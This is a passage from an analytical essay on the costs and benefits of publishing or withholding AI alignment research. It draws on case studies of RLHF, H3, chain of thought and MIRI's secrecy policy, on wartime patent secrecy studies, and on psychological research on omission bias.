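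RLHF is still the best candidate for a large spillover. OpenAI's training of GPT-3 might be a stronger example of safety-minded people speeding up AI, and Christiano considers it a much more plausible source of acceleration than RLHF. But he describes it as a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities, so it provides little evidence about the risks of publishing alignment research.

### H3 and interpretability

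Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or part of a word) with the others in a text. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. A state space model instead carries a compressed summary forward from token to token. H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos") is a 2022 design based on state space models. Its computation grows in proportion to *N* log *N* for a text of *N* tokens, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles it.

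State space models before H3 were bad at recalling particular tokens from earlier in a text. H3's designers studied this with a test called associative recall, in which a model reads pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of one symbol. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, points out that the designers credited Anthropic's interpretability research for their sketch of how a small attention model could solve the test.

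Anthropic's researchers had identified "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mrs". H3 has components that can do something similar without attention. The paper on Hyena, a later design based on H3, also thanks researchers who had worked out how transformers function.

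H3's designers reported that a hybrid version, which kept two attention layers, outperformed transformers of similar size. Their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, about a 65th of GPT-3's size. The forum post's author thought that such designs would probably not become the state of the art, and that H3 and Hyena would not shorten timelines much. A commenter knew of other cases in which designers credited interpretability, but did not know of any that had led to a real capability advance, especially one that persisted as models grew. Hendrycks likewise said he could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research.

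Those judgements need some revision. Mamba, a state space design from December 2023, built on H3's components, and its designers tested it on a task based on induction heads. Companies have since released much larger models that combine Mamba layers with attention, including AI21's Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. Part of H3's design has therefore survived in larger models, mainly as a way to process long texts more efficiently.

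It is unclear how much of this depended on interpretability. Researchers were using associative recall as a test years before Anthropic described induction heads, and H3's name refers to earlier work on state space models that was unrelated to Anthropic. The designers would probably have noticed the recall problem anyway, since their models performed worse than transformers. Anthropic's work may have helped them understand it sooner, though a gain of weeks or months seems more likely than years, and nobody has estimated it.

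The commenter who saw no lasting advances cautioned that few attempts to improve a model's design survive at scale, so each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect. Another commenter said that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that people had used it in more and better papers on capabilities than on alignment. If so, a small spillover could still outweigh the benefit. But this commenter's main example of a benefit was a method for steering a model by adding to its internal activity, and others quickly named more examples, so the count was at least incomplete.

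### Chain of thought and AI Dungeon

Chain-of-thought prompting is the closest thing this debate has to a test of delay. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* claims that the idea took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Once it became public, companies trained models to use it, and the models' capabilities rose significantly. The paper concludes that the delay "drastically slowed down progress", which would suggest that keeping ideas quiet can work.

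According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, however, users of GPT-3 and AI Dungeon discovered the technique in July 2020. The model failed at most simple multiplication, but it could often succeed if the user wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Enthusiasts discussed the technique widely, Gwern publicised it on his website, and he says several groups later rediscovered it.

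A post from that summer, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, supports Gwern's version. Its author got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by asking it to divide the job into steps, then using one copy to pick out the next number and another to keep the running total. The author published the prompts and called the idea unoriginal. In a 2026 article for *The Atlantic*, the journalist Reisner credited gamers on the message board 4chan. The players were early, but they did not keep the idea secret.

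The delay was also shorter than "a few years". Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2021 paper in which Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad", and the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues that popularized the term "chain of thought". Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, puts Wei's paper 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Academic researchers were thus about a year and a half behind the players.

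In the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano disputed that this gap slowed anything. He thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried it. He said AI companies had already discussed it many times internally, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. The authors replied that the better models the technique made possible had also attracted investment.

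Gwern gives some support to Christiano's account of the timing. The technique seemed to help only models with more than about 80 billion parameters, and few models that large existed in 2020. But GPT-3 was one of them, and the technique worked on it straight away, so the wait for better models can't explain the whole gap.

The gains could also be large. Gwern gives the example of a problem that requires a model to get five steps right. At 90% accuracy per step, the model solves about 60% of such problems, and at 99% it solves about 95%. Matuschak sees the episode as a sign that companies may not be able to discover everything a model can do before releasing it. If a model has undiscovered abilities, even a short remark about how to prompt it could have a noticeable spillover.

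Starting on chain-of-thought prompting earlier might have done little for the models that now reason at length. A commenter in *I'd say long reasoning wasn't really elicited by CoT prompting* argues that these models gain far more from extra computation than earlier methods allowed, and that prompting alone did not bring out this ability. If so, the important step was the later training, and making the prompt more widely known a year and a half earlier would have brought that training forward by much less than a year and a half.

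MIRI came close to the same idea while working on alignment. In 2021 it offered to pay for transcripts of text adventures annotated with the game master's thoughts, hoping to train models whose reasoning people could read. Nate Soares acknowledged that this might advance capabilities, and MIRI published the plan anyway. Models with visible reasoning arrived about three years later. That timing alone suggests a spillover, but a commenter who congratulated MIRI on its foresight doubted that the models came from training on texts like these.

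With chain of thought, capabilities work also helped alignment. *Astral Codex Ten's The Specter Of Neuralese* calls companies' use of it "purely a capabilities play" that happened to make models easier to monitor. An estimate that counts only what alignment research contributes to capabilities would leave out this benefit.

### What benchmarks can measure

Disputes like these would be easier to settle if researchers measured spillover when they published. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose reporting a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities. This would amount to a controlled comparison, in which researchers train the same model on the same data with and without the method, then test both versions on a range of general tasks. The two davinci models come close to such a comparison for RLHF, but OpenAI didn't design them as an experiment. Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer an "x-risk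 sheet", a form for discussing how a paper might affect the risk of catastrophe.

Hendrycks thinks results of this kind should determine what counts as safety research. Training an image classifier to resist adversarial inputs, for instance, usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. If such training ever became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, he would expect capabilities researchers to adopt it and would advise safety researchers to work on something else. This rule can correct a wrong first guess about whether work is safety research, but only after someone has done the work, and usually after they have published it.

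Ren and colleagues applied a different test in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale that best summarised the differences between models. Each model's position on that scale became its capabilities score. They then calculated how closely models' ranking on a safety benchmark matched their ranking on capabilities. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models nearly always do better on the safety benchmark, and a correlation near 0 means that capability barely predicts the result.

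Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, more capable models generally did worse because they knew more. Some measures of calibration correlated only weakly with capabilities, which fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to work on calibration instead of accuracy.

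These correlations show which benchmarks can mislead people about safety progress, but they don't measure how much a piece of research adds to capabilities. If companies make each new model larger and also train it better to refuse harmful requests, refusals and capabilities will rise together even if the refusal training adds nothing to capabilities. A method might also improve a safety score that has no correlation with capabilities and still make the model better at programming. Only a comparison of models with and without the method can show whether it improves capabilities.

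Even that comparison would have missed much of what happened with ChatGPT, because its main effect on timelines, according to both Christiano and his critic, came through investment and competition. Christiano argued on similar grounds that research on honesty and robustness has a spillover, since businesses hesitate to use systems that confidently make false statements or fail unpredictably. Hendrycks separates a model's commercial value from its general capabilities. He accepts that safer models may attract more use and so bring danger closer, but considers this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. He may be right about most safety research, but ChatGPT shows that a product can affect timelines more than its benchmark scores would suggest.

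### A known paper with an unknown effect

A spillover usually becomes known because someone releases a product or thanks earlier researchers in a paper, but neither shows how large the spillover was. The Hyena paper's acknowledgement says the work "would not have been possible" without several sources of help and inspiration. This is a common courtesy and isn't evidence of how much later the work would have happened without them. A company could also save a year by borrowing an idea and never acknowledge it. The known spillovers could therefore be larger or smaller than the typical one.

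If a second group later makes the same discovery independently, the time between the two discoveries can set an upper limit on how much sooner publication made the result available, provided that the first paper neither slowed nor helped the second group. Estimating the effect on timelines from this limit also requires guessing how much the result mattered and what else was holding the field back. Two well-informed people could agree on how much extra investment ChatGPT brought in and still differ several-fold on how much that investment affected timelines.

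A critic of publication can name the RLHF papers, their authors and the product that followed, ChatGPT. But nobody has observed how much later ChatGPT, or something like it, would have arrived without those papers.

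## Measuring research that was never done or never shared

When a researcher withholds a finding, the finding itself is only part of what the field loses, and sometimes the smallest part.

### What forgone research consists of

Suppose a researcher finds a new way to tell when a language model is lying and keeps it to herself. Other people lose the finding and whatever they would have built on it, such as a version that works on larger models. She loses the criticism readers would have sent. The field may also lose a student who would have read the paper and decided to work on the problem.

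An organisation could count the findings it has kept private, but research that was never done has left no findings to count. Even for private findings, the count would be a poor measure of value, because a few results usually matter far more than the rest, and people discover which ones by trying to use them.

Citations normally show what follow-on work a paper led to, but people can't cite a paper they haven't seen. Those who would have built on it spent their time on something else, so the loss is only the difference in value between the follow-on work and what they did instead.

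Criticism is often most valuable when an idea is wrong, because it stops the author from spending more time on it. An author who never hears the objection can't know how many months it would have saved. People who never joined the field are even harder to count, because nobody has a list of them and they may not know what would have drawn them in.

These losses overlap. A recruit may later do follow-on work and criticise other people's work, so adding separate estimates would count some of the loss twice.

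### MIRI's closed programme

The best-documented case of withholding in alignment research began in 2017, when MIRI started a set of projects to find new foundations for optimisation, the process that fits an AI system to its task. Most developers use gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI thought systems built that way would be too opaque to align.

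In MIRI's *2018 update*, Nate Soares announced that most of the organisation's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. It guarantees that rounding errors stay within those bounds, but it doesn't make computers faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Discoveries of that kind might open new directions in capabilities research, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI would make.

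He added that this worry matters less if AGI is close, because there would be little time for anyone to use MIRI's theory to build more capable systems. By that reasoning, the case for keeping such work secret weakens as existing methods approach AGI.

MIRI also expected secrecy to increase the amount of research it did. Soares and some of his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a lengthy process. If so, keeping results private can reduce the amount of research that people forgo because they fear where it might lead. However, the only evidence is the researchers' own impression, and the benefit would be smaller for people who didn't share the fear.

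The remaining reasons were practical. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares thought outsiders gained little from them. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, an earlier MIRI result on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks, which he considered substantial and which include most of the losses described above. MIRI would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers, speed up other people's work less, and get less feedback from outside. It would also have more trouble raising money and would take on the overhead of keeping secrets. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he expected the other drawbacks in full.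 He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

### How the programme ended

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. He did not mention secrecy as a possible cause.

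How much harm the secrecy did depends on which of his explanations for the failure is right. If the theory was flawed, outsiders lost little by not seeing the results, but a critic who spotted the flaw in 2018 could have saved MIRI about two years. If the theory was sound and MIRI carried it out badly, another group might have succeeded, so the loss could be large. If the problem was too difficult, extra people might have solved it or wasted their time too.

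So secrecy may have done harm even though the research failed. But openness might not have helped. Soares had guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the work of no practical interest, so perhaps few of them would have examined it closely. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment and might have dismissed objections from people who favoured those approaches.

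Lost funding is the only predicted cost that is easy to check. By its December 2020 update, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and expected to spend just over $7.4 million. It decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. Secrecy didn't cut off its funding, though donors might have given more to a programme they could inspect.

Outsiders cannot assess the rest because nobody ran the same programme in the open, and the people who chose the approach also judged its results. MIRI published some other work in 2020 but described it as unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so comparing it with the unpublished work would be misleading.

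The research MIRI withheld may not have been alignment research. In the discussion of *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, Byrnes pointed out that the secret ideas presumably had some bearing on alignment, which is a weaker claim than calling them alignment research. If many of them were ideas about how to build AGI, less alignment progress was lost and the reason for secrecy was stronger.

### "Overly cautious with infosec"

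307th's post quoted an unnamed person saying "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security) as evidence that MIRI's 2018 policy was still in force. That person was Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later and smaller MIRI project from September 2022 to September 2023. He was describing that team, not the programme that ended in 2020.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes the confidentiality rules for a team that Soares mentored for about one week in six. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were too close to capabilities insights. Members needed his approval to pass on anything he had told them, but could share their own ideas freely.

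In practice the members could not separate the two. The project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea they had might owe something to him. Before sharing one, they would have needed a long conversation about where each part of it came from. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything.

The fear behind the rules was that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence for this. He also doubted that the team would produce a breakthrough all at once, and suggested that a group like this could work in public until it had impressive results and then go private. The group would still get early criticism, but this wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks, as Soares did in 2018, that the danger of an early insight may take years to become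 apparent.

Kwa also describes a case of late criticism, which is rarely documented. Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher outside the project. He pointed out enough problems with the research that Kwa says he would have left earlier had he known about them. Kwa had already gone part-time in March 2023, so he probably lost some months of work.

His teammate Jeremy Gillen, by contrast, found the rules "basically reasonable". Gillen thought communication problems with Soares had slowed the project by about a factor of two, and Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and Soares's unusual research methods. Soares said he had been reluctant from the start to give the project much of his time. Secrecy was therefore one of several handicaps, and nobody on the team estimated how much it contributed. Kwa thought full access to Soares's ideas would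 probably have helped, but he wasn't sure.

### Ideas that nobody tests

Kwa's late conversation with Shlegeris fits a broader argument that Beren Millidge made in 2023. Millidge joined the alignment community broadly in favour of keeping dangerous ideas secret, but changed his mind after seeing how people did it in practice. His main objection is that secrecy removes the feedback that would show whether an idea was good.

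In machine learning, many clever ideas fail when someone tries them, and many unpromising ones succeed. Usually the only way to find out whether an idea works is to test it. But someone who believes an idea would advance capabilities has a reason not to test it, since the test would be capabilities research. The idea then remains "big, if true" indefinitely, and its author continues to overrate it.

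Secrecy also makes it harder to notice that an idea is old. Someone who has decided not to pursue an idea sees little point in a tedious literature search. Millidge says people often told him about a supposedly dangerous secret that had been in published papers for years and had shown mixed results. Even a real gap in the literature can be misleading, because researchers rarely publish failures. Several doctoral students may have tried the idea and moved on without writing it up.

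An author who makes these mistakes repeatedly will come to think that dangerous ideas are easy to find. Nobody can correct her, because they would have to see the idea to judge whether it is dangerous. Showing it to a few trusted colleagues helps, but Millidge expects them to be overloaded with requests and to lack much of the necessary knowledge. He thinks most of the insights a young field needs will come from people outside its first recognised group.

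This is a plausible account of how people go wrong, but Millidge does not say how many ideas he heard or how many were old. His sample is also biased, because people guard their most dangerous ideas most carefully. Outsiders also sometimes find something simple that the research literature has missed, as AI Dungeon players did with chain of thought.

His argument also lowers the estimate of what the field loses when researchers hide ideas. The field loses nothing if a hidden idea is already in the literature, and only a negative result if the idea doesn't work. The harm falls mainly on the researcher, who misjudges her own ideas and may drop good projects to avoid imaginary dangers. The benefit of withholding shrinks too, because secrecy protects nobody from an idea that is already public or doesn't work.

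### The newcomer's case

One newcomer has described this kind of damage from experience. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urged people to think carefully before publishing alignment research that applies to current AI methods. The post adapted Christiano's model to single papers, asking how many people would use a result for alignment and how many for capabilities. Because honest numbers would be nearly impossible to get, it recommended caution and seeking advice from someone more experienced.

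Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He wrote that their first ideas are likely to be wrong, that they improve by being wrong repeatedly, and that worrying about harm makes them anxious and more likely to leave. Another commenter agreed, despite believing the alignment field may have done serious harm by accelerating capabilities. That commenter was more worried about people with years of experience who had made real progress on the central problems of AGI.

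The author objected that wrongly believing a paper is good is harmless, but wrongly believing it is safe can have irreversible consequences. A commenter replied that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, so the decision should depend on the size of the expected harm. That is right, and for a typical first project the expected harm is probably tiny.

The author later added a note accepting Nanda's criticism. They wrote that they had been too new to judge how dangerous a piece of research was, and that avoiding even the most indirect contribution to capabilities had held back their own progress. They didn't retract the post entirely, and they still advise against publishing research that blatantly advances capabilities.

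If a beginner's work is unlikely to affect capabilities, it is also unlikely to contribute much to alignment. The main harm from withholding it is that the beginner learns more slowly or gives up. This author stayed and could describe the harm, but someone who gave up would probably not have returned to write a note.

Secrecy can also keep out people who have useful skills. In biosecurity, for example, an outside engineer can't offer to build a defence against a threat that specialists refuse to describe.

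### What patent secrecy cost

Economists have measured some of these losses for inventions that a government ordered kept secret and later released. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies US patent applications during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, covering inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who disclosed an invention under such an order could face two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once in late November 1945.

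The procedure made secrecy orders easier to impose than to lift. Four agencies reviewed applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough to impose an order. An agency that wanted to lift an order early needed the other three to agree. An official in 1945 described a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because the government chose the inventions it considered important. Gross (2019) used the programme's sudden end to avoid this problem in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, an earlier version of the study. A secret application filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He compared later citations of secret patents filed early and late in the programme, and used non-secret patents to adjust for ordinary differences between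 filing years.

On average, a secret patent filed in 1945 was 15% more likely to receive a citation than one filed in 1940. Applications that officials reviewed but did not order secret showed no such difference. The gap came from citations by other inventors, not from inventors citing their own earlier work. Both results suggest that secrecy itself reduced follow-on work.

The 15% compares long secrecy with short secrecy, so it doesn't measure the whole difference between secrecy and openness. It also leaves out whatever people failed to invent during the war, because American patents did not list citations until 1947. Gross got similar results by tracking new words from patent titles through later patents.

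Gross also found that firms with many secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, and some stopped patenting altogether for a time. This is the study's closest measure of research that was never done, though firms may have continued the research without patenting it.

The policy apparently kept the inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. Gross searched a large collection of books for words that had first entered the patent record in secret applications, and found that their use jumped after the war.

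de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, came closer to comparing secrecy with openness. They studied secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000, which lasted about four years on average. Nobody could cite these inventions while they were secret, so the economists went one step back and looked at the older, public patents on which each secret invention had built.

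They matched those older patents with others that had led to an openly published invention. Matched patents had the same technical class, application year and number of citations before the secrecy order. If the secret invention had been published and had inspired further work, some of that work would also have cited the older patent. The comparison covered 1,313 patents whose successors became secret and 3,176 whose successors did not.

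The secrecy orders reduced follow-on inventions by an estimated 40% while they were in force, and the shortfall continued after the orders ended. The fall was similar among companies outside the defence industry, which makes it less likely that the missing inventions existed but were kept secret.

Evidence on openness supports the same conclusion. The US patent office opened regional patent libraries between 1975 and 1997, and a study described by de Rassenfosse and colleagues found that local patenting rose after each opening. Gross cites research which found that the scientific boycott of Germany and its allies during and after the First World War reduced the production of basic science.

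These figures don't transfer directly to alignment research. A secrecy order hid the invention and delayed its patent, so some companies may have left a field because they could no longer profit from it. An alignment researcher who withholds a paper usually has no such income to lose. AI researchers may also rediscover ideas faster than inventors did in the 1940s, which would make the loss from withholding a paper smaller.

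Both patent studies also count every follow-on invention equally, but an alignment paper can lead to both alignment and capabilities work. If withholding a paper cut both by 40%, it would remove 40% of the good and 40% of the harm, which would be a net loss only if the paper would have done more good than harm. So even a perfect measure of lost follow-on work would not settle whether to withhold the paper.

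### Applying the designs to alignment

Gross's comparison of long and short secrecy is the easiest to adapt. An organisation that had kept papers private could release them together, and researchers could then compare papers withheld for different lengths of time. They would need to know when each paper was finished and released, and why it was withheld. They would also need to sort later citations into alignment and capabilities work, which Gross had no reason to do. The delays would have to be unrelated to the papers' quality or danger, which an organisation could ensure by choosing delays at random for borderline papers.

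This comparison would be difficult because it needs many papers. If half of the promptly released papers were cited within a given period, researchers would need roughly 700 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Gross's 15%. If delay reduced the share cited from 50% to 30%, about 90 in each group would be enough. Few alignment organisations have that many unpublished papers, so several would have to pool their records.

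The method of de Rassenfosse and colleagues would work even while papers remained secret. Organisations could give the reference lists of their withheld papers to a trusted outsider, who would check whether work building on those references had slowed compared with similar published papers. The lists might reveal what the secret work was about, so the outsider would have to keep them confidential. The method would also fail for references with thousands of citations, because one missing line of follow-on work would make little visible difference.

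Measuring work that nobody did would require records of people as well as papers. Researchers could adapt Gross's study of firms by comparing people whose employers introduced strict secrecy with similar people whose employers did not, and checking whether the first group changed topics. They would need private project lists, or several years of publications from after the rules ended, because the rules would reduce public output while in force whether or not people changed topics.

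Millidge's claims would be easier to test. When researchers decide that an idea is too dangerous to share, they could write a short, dated description and store it securely. A year or two later, a reviewer could check how many of the ideas had already been in the literature, how many had appeared since, and how many had worked when someone tried them. Even fifty descriptions would show whether few or most of the secret ideas were rediscoveries, though researchers might leave out the ideas that worried them most.

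Lost recruits would remain the hardest to measure. The study of patent libraries suggests opening private seminars or archives to some universities before others, then counting the new alignment researchers who come from each. Results would arrive slowly because a student may take years to publish a first paper, and the universities that waited would lose some recruits because of the delay.

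## Omission bias and whether it applies to withheld research

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. A researcher with this bias might know that publishing her paper would do more good for alignment than harm through spillover, and still withhold it because she would be the one causing that harm.

There are usually good reasons to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. People who fail to prevent a harm often don't know about it, while people who cause one by acting more often mean to. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) argue in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* that people are wrong to judge acts more harshly when knowledge and intentions are the same. They call this a bias because it can stop people from achieving their own goals, including unselfish ones.

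### Similar tendencies

Three other tendencies could produce the same behaviour in someone with an unpublished result.

| Tendency | What it is | How it might lead her to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Judging harm from acting as worse than harm from not acting | She minds harm from her paper more than equal harm from its absence. |
| Status quo bias | Preferring the current state of affairs | She keeps the result private because it is private now. |
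| Loss aversion | Giving losses more weight than gains of the same size | She gives lost time more weight than an equally valuable gain in alignment. |
| Opportunity cost neglect | Overlooking what a choice rules out | She never asks what other people would have done with the result. |

Omission bias and status quo bias are easy to confuse, because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separates them using situations that change unless somebody acts. In one story, Frank's investment manager asks whether he objects to switching his shares to another company. Frank doesn't object and loses out. Henry gets the same question, objects, keeps his old shares and loses the same amount. If people mainly dislike change, Frank should feel worse, but most of the 20 students asked thought Henry would.

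In another experiment, 50 students chose between options such as two loan plans. Ritov and Baron varied which option was the current one and, separately, which one a student would get by doing nothing. When varying the result of doing nothing changed a student's choice, the change favoured inaction about 70% of the time. When varying the current option changed a student's choice, the change favoured the current option only about half the time. These students therefore preferred inaction but showed little sign of attachment to the status quo.

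Loss aversion may be one cause of omission bias. If people compare every outcome with the result of doing nothing, harm from acting looks like a loss and harm from not acting looks like a missed gain. However, Spranca and colleagues thought this could explain only part of their results.

Opportunity cost neglect differs from the rest because the person doesn't weigh the forgone benefit at all. Shane Frederick and colleagues demonstrated it in 2009 by offering people a cheap DVD. More people chose to buy it when the alternative was described as not buying than when it was described as keeping the money for other purchases. Neglect made them more willing to act. A funder who looks at one application at a time may similarly approve it without thinking of better uses for the money. Opportunity cost neglect leads to too much withholding only when people focus on the option of withholding and overlook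 the benefits they would give up.

### How people judge harmful acts and omissions

Spranca and colleagues gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who faces a famous opponent in a final. John knows a salad dressing will make his opponent ill. In some versions he recommends it, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. In every version, he wants his opponent to eat it. Thirty-seven students (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than either version of the recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident tries to protect a fellow townsperson by either lying to the police or keeping quiet, and 68% judged the silence less harshly.

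Most of the students who made the distinction said John had done less to cause the illness when he kept quiet. People also seem to excuse harm that would have happened without them. In a later experiment, a soldier avoids a difficult mission by letting a radio message fail. About half of the 27 students judged him more harshly if he was blocking the antenna by standing beside it than if the antenna was already pointing the wrong way. He did nothing in either case, but in the second the message would have failed even if he had been somewhere else.

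Withheld research fits this excuse well, since nobody would have the result if the researcher had never entered the field. But Spranca and colleagues say the right comparison is with the other options a person actually has, which for this researcher include publishing. An author who publishes something that others were about to discover has a better excuse, because withholding it would have changed little.

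*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the tennis and accident experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. Each person read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare an act with an omission in the same story. People still rated the acts as more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. If one reader of each ending were picked at random, the reader of the harmful act would give the harsher judgment about 63% of the time.

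These readers also thought that the people who acted had intended the harm more, so part of the difference may be a reasonable inference about motives. Spranca and colleagues had tried to rule this out in another experiment by making clear that John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it anyway. They did the same for the witness's lie. Of the 35 students who saw equal intentions in at least one of the stories, 12, or about a third, still judged an act to be worse, and none judged an omission to be worse.

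### What people choose for themselves

The bias looks weaker when people make decisions than when they judge other people. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 students about an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In 13% of the comparisons, students rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the treatment was the riskier option, they preferred it in only 2%.

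Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to consider a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children through side effects. The students gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still require it. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 saves lives overall, so someone who cared only about the number of deaths would accept 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high, and 23% would accept no deaths at all.

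The students were much more tolerant if the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, with 47% accepting the maximum. Many students apparently objected to causing the death of a child who would otherwise have lived, even when more children would survive overall.

Some evidence comes from choices that parents made outside the laboratory. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and 103 replied. The 43 who had refused the vaccine for their children, or said they would, showed more omission bias than the others, even after the researchers controlled for how dangerous each parent believed the vaccine to be. But parents who had already refused might have adopted this reasoning afterwards to justify their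 decision, and readers of such a magazine are not typical parents.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues, combined 21 samples from 13 articles on omission bias. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anywhere from slight to large. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for this.

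The best-supported research on omission bias isn't about decisions, such as whether to withhold a paper. But a researcher with little omission bias herself may still expect colleagues to judge her more harshly for publishing a harmful paper than for withholding a useful one. Their bias would then give her a reason to withhold. Parents may think similarly about vaccination. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* found that parents with a stronger omission bias expected to feel more to blame for a vaccine's side effects.

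The size of the effect may also depend on a person's role. An early summary of the meta-analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, suggested that it may be weaker when the person deciding has a lot of responsibility for those affected. Ritov and Baron's vaccination paper cites work in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias, towards acting. Alignment researchers who see preventing an AI catastrophe as their job may be in that position. However, the students in the brain damage experiment showed omission bias at least as much when they imagined being a public health official as when they imagined being the patient.

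### The objection that regret explains the choices

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that the vaccination studies had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate or that such reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. If they had generally preferred inaction, most should have refused.

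Connolly and Reb also thought that the way earlier studies measured people's preferences could make a majority seem opposed to vaccination when it was not. One of Ritov and Baron's results shows how an average can mislead. They told 40 students that a vaccine would kill 10 in 100,000 children and asked how many the disease would have to kill before they would vaccinate. The average answer was 2,584, but a single student who answered 100,000 would have raised it by 2,500, so the average could suggest a large bias even if most students showed little.

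Ritov and Baron wrote that most of their participants showed no omission bias, but that a substantial minority could still affect public policy. The objection is strong against the claim that most people have the bias, which they did not make. A biased minority could matter in alignment research too, especially if its members run organisations or approve grants.

Connolly and Reb argued that people chose whichever option they expected to regret less if it turned out badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few participants mentioned action or inaction as such when they explained their choices.

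This explanation still predicts too much withholding in alignment research, perhaps more reliably than omission bias does. A parent can regret either decision, because an unvaccinated child may catch the disease. A researcher who publishes a paper may regret it if a company later uses her method. If she withholds the paper, she will probably never learn what it would have achieved, so no particular event will make her regret the decision. She might still come to feel a general regret about work she never shared, like the newcomer who avoided anything related to capabilities.

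### Whether withholding is an omission

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whom Spranca and colleagues discuss, pointed out that there are usually far more ways of not doing something than of doing it. By this standard, withholding a result is an omission. Someone has to write and submit a paper to publish the result, and there are only a few ways to do that, while almost anything else a researcher does that day leaves it unpublished. This is true even in a university department where everyone publishes, although scientists generally expect one another to publish and withholding can therefore look like a deliberate departure from normal practice.

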